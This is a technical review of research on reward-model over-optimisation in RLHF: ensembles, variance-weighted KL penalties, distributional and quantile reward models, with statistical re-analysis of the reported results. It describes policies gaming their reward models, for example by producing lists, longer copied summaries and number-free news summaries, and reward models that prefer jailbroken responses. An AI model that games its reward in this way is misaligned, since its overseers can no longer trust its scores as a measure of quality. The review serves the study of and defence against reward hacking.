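A learned reward is a proxy for what people want. As a policy trains against it, the proxy score keeps rising, while the true quality of the responses rises at first and then often falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which a policy scores highly by exploiting errors in the reward model.

Detecting over-optimisation requires a measure of true quality. Coste and colleagues use a setup that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators. This gold model has 7 billion parameters. It labels pairs of responses, smaller proxy models learn from those labels, and the gold model then scores the policy trained on the proxies. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues also flip 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

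The policy was Pythia 1.4B, and the main ensemble had five proxies of 44 million parameters each. Coste and colleagues tested two ways of optimising the reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, changes the policy in small steps.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single proxy, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. Over-optimisation never occurred with the minimum or the variance penalty, and occurred with the mean only when the labels were noisy.

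With PPO, training on the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent over-optimisation, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. This is consistent with a policy trained on the mean moving towards responses that some of the models overrate.

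The main PPO comparison averages three training runs per method, and most of the other comparisons use one. The repeated runs retrain only the policy, so they don't show how much the result depends on the particular five reward models. Coste and colleagues also chose the KL penalty for each method by its final gold score, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, where no gold score is available.

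### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles faithfully.

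The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. Similar accuracy on the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that two reward models would lead to the same policy.

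The main evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human data. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen using a single reward model beat those from the starting policy in 85.3% of comparisons on average. This rose to 87.3% using the mean of five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and to 90% using the mean of five with separate pretraining runs. Separate pretraining also did better on this task when the evaluator was PaLM-2, a language model not trained on the preference data (p < 0.001), but on the assistant task PaLM-2's ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

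Both papers find that an ensemble beats the average single reward model and that adding a KL penalty helps further, but they differ on whether risk aversion helps. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between combination rules. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. Much of the gain over a single model must therefore come from averaging out errors, which a risk-neutral objective also does. Isolating the effect of risk aversion requires comparing the minimum with the mean of the same models.

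Noise may explain much of the difference. The proxies in the Coste experiments were tiny and often trained on mislabelled data, so they had large individual errors that a cautious rule could guard against. In the other paper, the minimum did slightly better than the mean only for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

### Errors that every member shares

Model i gives the score rᵢ = g + s + eᵢ, where g is the gold reward, s is an error that all members share, and eᵢ is the model's own error. The mean of the scores is g + s plus the average of the eᵢ, and the minimum is g + s plus the lowest eᵢ. The variance doesn't depend on s. All three rules therefore leave the shared error at full size, and adding members with the same error doesn't reduce it.

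Taking the minimum may also do little about the individual errors. If they are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lowest of five is on average 1.16σ below zero. When σ is the same for every response, this lowers all expected rewards by the same amount, which does not change the policy's incentives. The minimum favours different responses from the mean only where the models disagree more about some responses than others.

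Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models in an ensemble shared errors in every task. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. Summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. In each case the reward models all pushed the policy the same way, so comparing their scores did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because training moves the policy far from the data, into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

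The judge can also share the reward models' errors. PaLM-2 detected more reward hacking than the large T5 judge, which was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models.

A gain in the learned tail can disappear under the gold reward when the models share an error. Suppose five models give response C scores of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and its gold reward is 2. All five give response D a score of 1.8 because they overrate lists, and its gold reward is 1. Switching from C to D raises the minimum from 1 to 1.8 but halves the gold reward. D also scores higher under the variance penalty with w = 0.5, by 1.8 to 1.75, while C has the higher mean. Agreement between models is evidence of a good response only if their errors are largely independent.

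Some of the gain can vanish even when the reward models' errors are independent. The response with the highest minimum score out of thousands is likely to be one where even that minimum is too high, so a fresh ensemble would tend to score it lower. For the same reason, evaluating a policy with the reward models that trained it exaggerates the improvement.

Separate pretraining makes the members more diverse, but it takes a lot of compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticises even ordinary fine-tuned ensembles for the memory and compute they need. Designs that share most of the network need less of both. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys several, including linear output layers on one shared model and ensembles of small trainable adapters, and cites a comparison in which the adapters were more effective against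 reward hacking.

### Ten reward models and a variance-weighted KL penalty

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, used the ensemble method that needs the least compute. They partly trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, froze everything except its output layer, and trained ten such layers, or heads, in parallel. The heads had the same data and settings, but their scores for the same response typically had a variance of about 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a 2-point lead wins 88% of comparisons. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

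It is unclear how much of this spread reflects uncertainty about human preferences. Fitting a linear head to fixed features is a convex problem, so heads trained to convergence on the same data should end up with nearly the same score differences. These heads were trained for only half a pass through the data, so their spread partly reflects their starting weights. They also share many errors because they use the same frozen model.

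Instead of subtracting the variance from the reward, Banerjee and Gopalan use it to weight the KL penalty. The reward for a response becomes

r(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where σ² is the variance of the ten scores. (Their first experiment used σ instead of σ².) PPO treats this quantity as a fixed reward for each response, so it settles where all responses to a prompt earn the same amount, which gives

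π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp[(r(x, y) − c) / (β · σ²(x, y))]

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. When the heads disagree strongly about a response, its probability stays close to its starting value. An ordinary variance penalty would push it below that value. The paper's own formula for the optimal policy leaves out c, and would therefore give a different policy if every reward rose by the same amount, which should make no difference.

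### The three-option simulation

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, illustrate the method with three options whose true rewards increase from the first to the third. The estimate for the first is very noisy, and the starting policy picks each option a third of the time. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, a policy that ignored the noise had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy. Taking the variances into account lowered the chance to 0.15%. (This can't be a simple count, because 0.15% of 1,000 is 1.5.)

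For example, suppose three options have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the estimates of those rewards have standard errors of 3, 0.3 and 0.3. A small step in the direction of the estimates makes the policy worse whenever the first estimate is higher than the third, which happens 37% of the time. If the step gives less weight to estimates with higher variance, the result depends almost entirely on comparing the second and third options, and the chance of making the policy worse falls to 11%.

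Banerjee and colleagues prove that the variance-weighted step is never the riskier of the two, but their proof doesn't require the new probabilities to sum to 1. Adding that requirement preserves the ranking but can greatly change the size of the risk reduction. In the example above, the formula from the proof gives a risk of practically zero instead of 11%. The simulation also assumes independent errors with known variances, but a variance estimated from ten heads has a relative error of about 47% and doesn't capture errors the heads share.

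### Testing whether two variances differ

The claim about trained language models is that repeated training should give more consistent results with the variance-weighted penalty. Each policy therefore contributes one number, its average gold reward over the test prompts. If the claim is right, these numbers should vary less between policies trained with the penalty than between policies trained with the other method.

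The standard test divides the larger sample variance by the smaller. If the true variances are equal and the numbers are normally distributed, this ratio follows a known distribution, the F distribution, which depends only on how many policies each method has. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the ratio must exceed these values:

| Policies per method | Variance ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39 |
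| 5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 1.6 |

With three policies per method, one sample standard deviation must be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant in the test. For 80% power, an experimenter needs about 19 policies per method if one true standard deviation is twice the other, and about 68 if one true variance is twice the other.

The test is sensitive to its assumption of normality, because a few extreme policies can produce a large ratio on their own. Levene's test is more robust and compares the average distance of values from their group's centre. Both tests assume that the policies are independent.

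### The GPT-2 experiments

Both versions of the work fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a reward model based on Llama-3-8B as the gold reward. They adjusted β so both methods moved about equally far from the starting policy. This matters because a stronger KL penalty alone would make trained policies more alike.

| Version | Policies per method | Mean, ordinary PPO | Mean, variance-weighted | Variance, ordinary PPO | Variance, variance-weighted |
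|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| 2025 | 80 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.012 |

The variance ratios are 5.0 and 6.3, well above the thresholds of 1.9 and 1.6. In 2024, four policies trained on each of the ten heads, so the policies weren't fully independent. Even if they count as only ten per method, the ratio of 5.0 is above the resulting threshold of 4.0. The reduction in spread is therefore well supported for GPT-2.

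It is less clear whether variance weighting lowers the score. In the 2024 version, the starting policy scored 0.19, so variance weighting lost most of the improvement that ordinary PPO achieved. The gap of 0.12 between the methods is about 2.8 standard errors if the policies are independent. In the 2025 version, the variance-weighted policies scored 0.03 higher, which is within the noise. The two versions used different prompts, and the second trained every policy on the mean of the ten heads instead of on one head.

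Policies whose scores vary less can still be more likely to do worse than the starting policy. If the 2024 scores were normally distributed, about 39% of the variance-weighted policies would fall below 0.19, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The worst tenth of the variance-weighted policies would still score better, averaging 0.03, compared with −0.09 for the worst tenth of the ordinary ones. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues measured this risk directly and found that 5% of the variance-weighted policies and 29% of the ordinary ones did worse than the starting policy (p = 0.00003).

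But all the policies in the 2025 experiment trained on the same ensemble, so their spread comes from randomness in policy training and sampling. The theory, however, is about variation in the reward estimates themselves. Testing it would take many ensembles, each with its own policies. The 2024 design with ten heads comes closer, although the heads all share one frozen model.

The 2025 paper adds six experiments without a separate gold reward, using Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A language model estimated the range of scores, from 1 to 100, that a diverse population would give a text for its aesthetic value. The training reward was a random draw from this range and the "true" reward was its midpoint, so the evaluation used the training reward with the noise removed. The variance ratios were between 2.5 and 9.0, and the means were nearly equal.

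In three of the six, however, the reported difference in risk is not statistically significant when the p-value is recalculated. Banerjee and colleagues report p = 0.028 for risks of 41% and 48%, but with 80 policies per method the test they name gives about 0.19. The other two p-values should be about 0.24 instead of roughly 0.04.

Differences of opinion across a population are rater disagreement, not reward uncertainty, and penalising their variance has a different purpose. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra) penalises variance between separate criteria, such as safety and formatting, so that a high score on one can't make up for failure on another. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this method scored 0.261 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, against 0.215 for a method that averages the criteria (p < 0.001).

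### How a tail objective amplifies reward errors

Risk-averse training can also make a policy more sensitive to errors in its reward model. CVaR averages only the worst α share of outcomes, so an error there counts 1/α times as much as it does in the mean. Suppose a reward model overrates 5% of outcomes by one point, and all of them still rank in the worst tenth. The mean is then too high by 0.05, but CVaR at α = 0.1 is too high by 0.5.

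Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse a learner that sees one comparison in each of K episodes, where an adversary may flip up to C of the labels. They bound the learner's regret, its total shortfall in CVaR relative to the best policy. With clean labels, the leading term of the bound grows as √(K/α), and flipped labels add a term that grows as C/α. Moving from the mean (α = 1) to α = 0.1 therefore multiplies the clean-label term by about 3.2 and the flipped-label term by 10. These are upper bounds, so the actual regret may be smaller.

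Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where the current reward estimate is most uncertain, since a flipped label does the most damage there. They tested it on a synthetic problem with nine options, α = 0.2 and 20 flipped labels in 6,000 episodes. Average regret ranged from 2,603 to 2,700 across the attacks, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for the same method with equal weights. The weighted version had lower regret in all ten paired trials under every attack. Both methods maximise CVaR, so the experiment doesn't compare risk-averse with risk-neutral training.

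Ni and Lai compute CVaR over outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies to the scores of an ensemble. The minimum of five scores is CVaR at α = 0.2, which gives the lowest-scoring model a weight of 1, compared with 1/5 in the mean. If one faulty model gives a good response far too low a score, the minimum equals that score, while the mean falls by only a fifth of the error. If the faulty model scores a bad response far too high, the minimum is unaffected, but the mean still rises by a fifth of the error.

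## Raters who disagree: distributional preference learning and jailbreaks

The reward models in an ensemble learn from comparisons pooled across annotators. If the annotators apply different standards, every model learns the same blend of those standards, so the models can agree closely about a response that the annotators disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what that blend is and built reward models intended to recover the disagreement behind it.

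In the paper, "hidden context" includes differences between annotators, differences between instructions, facts missing from the model's input, and inconsistency in people's choices. In one example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

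### Why pooled comparisons produce a Borda count

Suppose option a is worth u(a, z) to a rater with hidden context z, and each rater picks the option worth more to them. Without z, we can learn only p(a, b) from the comparisons, the share of raters who prefer a to b. The Borda count of option a is its average win rate, the mean of p(a, b) over every other option b. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

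Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option a as that option actually had:

Σ_b exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = Σ_b p(a, b)

Predicted wins increase with an option's score, so an option with more wins must have a higher score.

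The proof uses three options to show that this can differ from ranking by the mean. The last column of the table adds CVaR over raters at α = 0.1.

| Option | Worth to 60% of raters | To 30% | To 10% | Mean | Average win rate | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 0 |
| G | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% | 1 |
| H | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% | 2 |

F ranks first by mean value to raters, G by the reward model's score, and H by CVaR. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.03 for F, 1.17 for G and 0 for H. These scores imply that F wins 46% of its comparisons with G, but it wins 60%. A policy that maximises the average learned reward would choose G, so risk-neutral training on pooled comparisons doesn't necessarily maximise average value to raters.

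The Borda count also equals an option's average percentile in the raters' own rankings. The strength of a rater's preference between two responses therefore matters only through the number of options ranked between them. A rater who puts a response last because they consider it dangerous has no more influence than one who puts it last for its tone. This can hurt a minority with a lot at stake, but it also limits the influence of a few people with extreme views. Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, for instance by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

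The two rankings agree if raters' deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one, for every option. But no method can always recover the mean from comparisons, however many there are. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone and half of the raters prefer option b. If b is worth 3 to that half and −1 to the rest, its mean is 1. If b is instead worth 1 to that half and −3 to the rest, its mean is −1, but the comparisons are the same.

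Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that a group of raters dictates the whole ranking once its share of the data exceeds (n − 1)/(n + m). Here n is the number of options, and m is the smallest number of options that the group ranks between any two whose order raters dispute. In the table, n is 3 and m is 0, so the threshold is two thirds, and the 60% who love F fall short of it.

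Lin and Brown also trained reward models for simulated robots on data in which the majority contributed ten times as many comparisons as the others. The models over-rewarded the majority's preferred speed but still scored safe behaviour above unsafe, because all the raters agreed about safety. When raters judge only helpfulness, their comparisons don't contain this agreement about safety.

### Reward models that output a distribution

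For distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with two kinds of output layer.

The mean-and-variance model outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. When raters prefer response a to response b, its loss is

−log Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction inside is the gap in means divided by the standard deviation of the difference, so Φ gives the probability that a random score for a exceeds a random score for b.

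The categorical model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Its loss is −log[P(u_a > u_b) + ½ · P(u_a = u_b)], where u_a and u_b are independent draws from the two distributions. A small bonus for spreading out the probabilities stabilises training but also widens the distributions.

To measure hidden context across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the explained variance from regression:

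r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ²(a)])

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and E[σ²(a)] is the average variance within each response's distribution. If r² is 0.6, then under the model, hidden context accounts for 40% of the variation.

They first tested the method on options numbered from 0 to 1. All raters valued an option a below 0.8 at a. For options from 0.8 upwards, half of the raters valued a at 2a and the rest valued it at 0. The mean value of each option is therefore a, so option 1 has the highest mean, but its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as that of option 0.45. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, and the distributional models gave high variance to the options above 0.8.

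Real data are harder, because win rates give little information about which response is the divisive one. When each prompt has only two responses, the loss depends on a single win rate. Suppose a jailbroken response, in which a trick in the prompt got a chatbot to comply with a harmful request, wins 69% of its comparisons with a refusal. A mean of 1 for the jailbroken response and 0 for the refusal fits this exactly if one standard deviation is 2 and the other is close to 0, regardless of which response has the larger one. But the ranking by 0.01 quantile, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, does depend on this. If the jailbroken response has the larger standard deviation, its quantile is about −3.7 and the refusal ranks first with about 0. If the refusal has the larger one, its quantile is about −4.7 and the jailbroken response ranks first with about 1.

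Which of these the network learns depends on how it generalises from other prompts. Refusals can also divide raters, because those who want help dislike them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this identification problem by adding coarse quality labels to the comparisons.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it cannot represent the two camps that raters may form. If nine raters in ten score a response at 1 and the tenth scores it at −2, the 0.01 quantile of the scores is −2 and the 0.2 quantile is 1. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts these quantiles at −1.4 and about −0.06. The categorical model can represent two camps, and so can the model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), whose outputs more often have several peaks when human raters disagree more.

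### The jailbreak comparison

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in one half and the more harmless response in the other. The criterion is hidden context for a reward model trained on both halves together.

In the original data, however, models could infer the criterion from the prompt. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, and models learned to judge responses to those prompts by harmlessness and responses to the others by helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This makes the hidden context partly artificial. The labels are also noisy, since GPT-3.5 chose the same response as the human annotator 63% of the time when both applied the same criterion.

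Explained variance (r²) fell when the criteria were mixed. For mean-and-variance models, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. For categorical models, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order. Because the two kinds of model give different values for the same data, r² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same kind of model. It was well below 1 on most of the single-criterion data, so mixed criteria are not the only source of the spread.

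The jailbreak test used existing responses from ChatGPT and Claude to jailbreak prompts that Wei and colleagues collected in 2023. Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the 187 prompts on which one chatbot responded safely and the other did not. They checked which response each reward model scored higher, and also measured the models' accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

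| Reward model | Training data | Score used | Jailbroken response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | Single | 98 (52.4%) | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | Single | 7 (3.7%) | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | Single | 47 (25.1%) | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Combined | Mean | 57 (30.5%) | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Combined | 0.01 quantile | 38 (20.3%) | 66.4% |
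| Categorical | Combined | Mean | 60 (32.1%) | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Combined | 0.01 quantile | 25 (13.4%) | 66.2% |

The categorical model chose the jailbroken response 60 times when using the mean and 25 times when using the 0.01 quantile, with no loss of accuracy. The same switch lowered the mean-and-variance model's count from 57 to 38, but also lowered its accuracy by 2 points. Accuracy matters because a reward model can avoid jailbreaks by favouring every refusal. The model trained only on harmlessness chose the jailbroken response 7 times, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

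The improvement is smaller when measured against the ordinary reward model. When responses were ranked by mean score, both distributional models preferred the jailbroken response more often than the ordinary model did, so part of the gain from using the quantile only reverses that increase. The categorical model was also 2 points less accurate than the ordinary model, whether it used the mean or the quantile.

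The choice of 0.01 may matter less than it appears. With two equally common criteria, an ideal distribution would have two equal lumps, and every quantile below 0.5 would lie in the lower one. Tail fractions of 0.01 and 0.4 should then give similar rankings of responses, but Siththaranjan and colleagues report only 0.01.

They did not train a policy on any of these scores. They claim in their abstract to reduce "subsequent jailbreak vulnerability", which assumes that a policy will produce whatever its reward model prefers. But a policy isn't limited to choosing between two given responses, and training could lead it to harmful ones whose lower quantile the reward model overestimates. Xu and colleagues trained small language models on a risk-averse version of the method, but did not train matching models on the mean. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) trained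 one risk-averse policy and one that used the mean, with a different distributional reward model.

### McNemar's test and exact intervals

The mean and the quantile score the same 187 prompts, so their outcomes are paired. McNemar's test is the standard way to compare paired yes-or-no outcomes. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the mean ranks the jailbroken response higher, and c the number on which only the quantile does. These b + c prompts are the discordant pairs. Prompts on which the two scores agree add equally to both totals, so the difference between the totals is b − c.

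If the two scores had the same underlying rate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in b + c tosses. With more than about 25 discordant pairs, p is approximately below 0.05 when (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84. A significant result at the 0.05 level requires at least six discordant pairs, since a 5–0 split has p = 0.06 and a 6–0 split has p = 0.03.

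Siththaranjan and colleagues publish the totals but not b and c, though the totals limit what b and c can be. For the categorical model, b − c is 60 − 25 = 35, and both scores are higher for the jailbroken response on between 0 and 25 prompts. The table shows hypothetical splits for each model when this overlap is as large as possible, when it is what unrelated scores would have by chance, and when it is zero.

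| Reward model | Both prefer jailbroken | Only the mean (b) | Only the quantile (c) | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | 25 | 35 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Categorical | 8 | 52 | 17 | 0.00003 |
| Categorical | 0 | 60 | 25 | 0.0002 |
| Mean-and-variance | 38 | 19 | 0 | 0.000004 |
| Mean-and-variance | 12 | 45 | 26 | 0.03 |
| Mean-and-variance | 0 | 57 | 38 | 0.06 |

The categorical result is significant however much the two scores overlap. The mean-and-variance result is also significant unless the scores overlap less than expected by chance, which is unlikely because both summarise the same distribution.

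The categorical quantile's 25 is also significantly lower than the ordinary model's 47 for every possible overlap between the two sets of prompts, with p about 0.01 at worst. The mean-and-variance quantile's 38 is significantly lower only if it preferred the jailbroken response on at most four prompts where the ordinary model did not. These comparisons are between separately trained networks, and Siththaranjan and colleagues report no repeated training, so another seed might change the counts. All of these tests also treat the prompts as independent, so the true p-values are higher if many prompts share a jailbreak technique.

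The usual interval for a single rate, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is unreliable when the count is small. An exact binomial interval instead contains the true rates that are compatible with the count. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher has a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which a count this low or lower has that probability. For 25 prompts out of 187, the exact interval is 8.8% to 19.1%. For 7 out of 187, it is 1.5% to 7.6%, compared with 1.0% to 6.5% by the usual method. With no failures in 20 trials, the usual interval has zero width, but the exact one extends from 0% to 17%.

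### Disagreement between real annotators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested distributional models on naturally occurring disagreement. They used the individual labels from MultiPref, which has four annotators per comparison, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons.

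They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and evaluated them on 500 comparisons from each dataset. They measured accuracy at predicting annotators' choices, and AUROC, the probability that a model's disagreement score is higher for a randomly chosen disputed comparison than for a randomly chosen undisputed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
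|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, unlike on HH-RLHF, the original loss predicted choices far less accurately than Bradley-Terry. Its AUROC for detecting disputes was 0.549, compared with 0.5 for chance. About 11% of MultiPref comparisons are strongly disputed, so 500 comparisons contain about 55 of them. This gives the AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.04, so 0.549 is not clearly above chance.

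The revised loss uses ties and the strength of each preference, and it accounts for the correlation between an annotator's ratings of two similar responses. It restored the accuracy, and its AUROC on MultiPref was nearly three standard errors above chance. The classifier, which learns from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons, had the highest AUROC on HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues also examined why annotators disagreed. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the disputed MultiPref comparisons they categorised and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32% respectively. A low quantile penalises responses that divide raters over length as well as those that divide them over harm. Training on it could therefore push a policy towards inoffensive style as well as safety, and the jailbreak test can't detect this because it compares only safe and harmful responses.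 In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a co-author of the original paper says the method's main use is detecting hidden context. He recommends treating high variance as a reason to examine the data more closely and try to record more of the missing context.

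## One training run per policy: the quantile reward model experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on their lower quantiles. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), Nicolai Dorka built a different distributional reward model and used it to train two policies, one to maximise the mean of the predicted distribution and the other to maximise a risk-averse utility of it. Both policies used the same reward model, so that can't be the source of a difference between them, but Dorka trained only one policy per objective.

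### Quantile regression

Ordinary regression minimises squared error, which leads it to predict the mean. Quantile regression predicts the α-quantile instead, by penalising overestimates and underestimates at different rates. For a label l and a prediction q, the loss is

α · (l − q) if l ≥ q, and (1 − α) · (q − l) if l < q

At α = 0.05, an overestimate adds 19 times as much to the loss as an underestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is low. The total loss is lowest when a share α of the labels lies below the prediction q, for the same reason that the best threshold η in the CVaR formula is the α-quantile.

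Suppose ten similar responses are rated on a scale from 0 to 1, and eight receive 0.8 while two receive 0.2. At α = 0.1, predicting 0.2 gives a total loss of 8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48 and predicting 0.8 gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.08, so 0.2 is the better prediction. At α = 0.5, the losses are 2.4 and 0.6, so 0.8 is better. Minimising squared error would give a prediction of 0.68, a rating that none of the responses received.

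Dorka intends the predicted spread to represent disagreement that more data would not remove. But the ratings in the example belong to ten different responses. The two low ratings might come from raters who dislike this type of response, or those two responses might each contain a factual error that the model's features don't reveal. Quantile regression predicts the same distribution in both cases. Distinguishing them would require several ratings of each response, and Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting labels to future work.

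### From 19 attributes to one reward

The quantile reward model starts from a version of Llama-3 8B that other researchers had trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. Dorka froze this network and fitted linear layers to its internal features. Each of 19 attributes got 19 layers, one for each quantile from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each of these 361 regressions used at most 60,000 ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. He also adjusted the estimates to depend less on verbosity.

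The model card for *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* lists five attributes that concern code, such as readability and style, and only one that is explicitly about safety. Most of the others concern general quality, such as helpfulness, coherence and truthfulness. A low quantile of the final reward therefore need not mean that anyone considers a response dangerous.

A second network, the gating network, decides how much each attribute counts. It reads the prompt and outputs 19 positive weights that add up to 1, so it can favour the code attributes when a user asks for a program. The final quantile at each level is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at that level:

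Q(α) = g₁ · Q₁(α) + … + g₁₉ · Q₁₉(α)

where Qₘ(α) is the α-quantile for attribute m and gₘ is its weight. Dorka trained the gating network on human and model-generated comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the mean of the final distribution as the score. The weights therefore depend on how well they rank responses by their means, and nothing in this step checks whether the spread is right.

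On RewardBench, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, the quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single number per attribute, scored 90.8, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied the frozen network scored 83.6. ArmoRM scored higher than the quantile model on the safety questions, 92.2 to 91.1. The quantile model's scores also use only the mean of its predicted distribution. Dorka reports no test of the quantiles themselves, such as checking whether about 5% of new ratings for an attribute fall below its predicted 0.05 quantile.

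The grid of quantiles can also miss rare low ratings. If 4% of raters would give a response 0 and the rest would give it 1, all 19 quantiles are 1, so the response appears to have no spread and no utility computed from those quantiles can penalise the low ratings.

### Averaging quantiles and mixing distributions

The final output is a weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles, which is not a mixture of their distributions, although Dorka calls it one. Drawing from a mixture means picking an attribute at random according to the weights, then drawing a score from that attribute's distribution. If two attributes have equal weights and no spread, and a response scores 0 on one and 1 on the other, the mixture gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the weighted sum is 0.5 at every quantile.

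| | Averaged quantiles | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores | 0.5 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 quantile | 0.5 | 0 |
| Certainty equivalent at λ = 5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The means agree, but the tail no longer reflects disagreement between the attributes. A response that is very helpful but completely unsafe can look the same as one that is mediocre on both. Under the mixture, a risk-averse objective would score the mediocre response much higher.

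At any tail fraction, averaging quantiles gives a CVaR at least as high as the mixture's. The CVaR of the averaged quantiles is the weighted average of the attributes' own CVaRs, and the general formula for CVaR uses the best threshold η for each attribute in that average. The mixture uses one threshold for all of them, which can lower the CVaR but never raise it.

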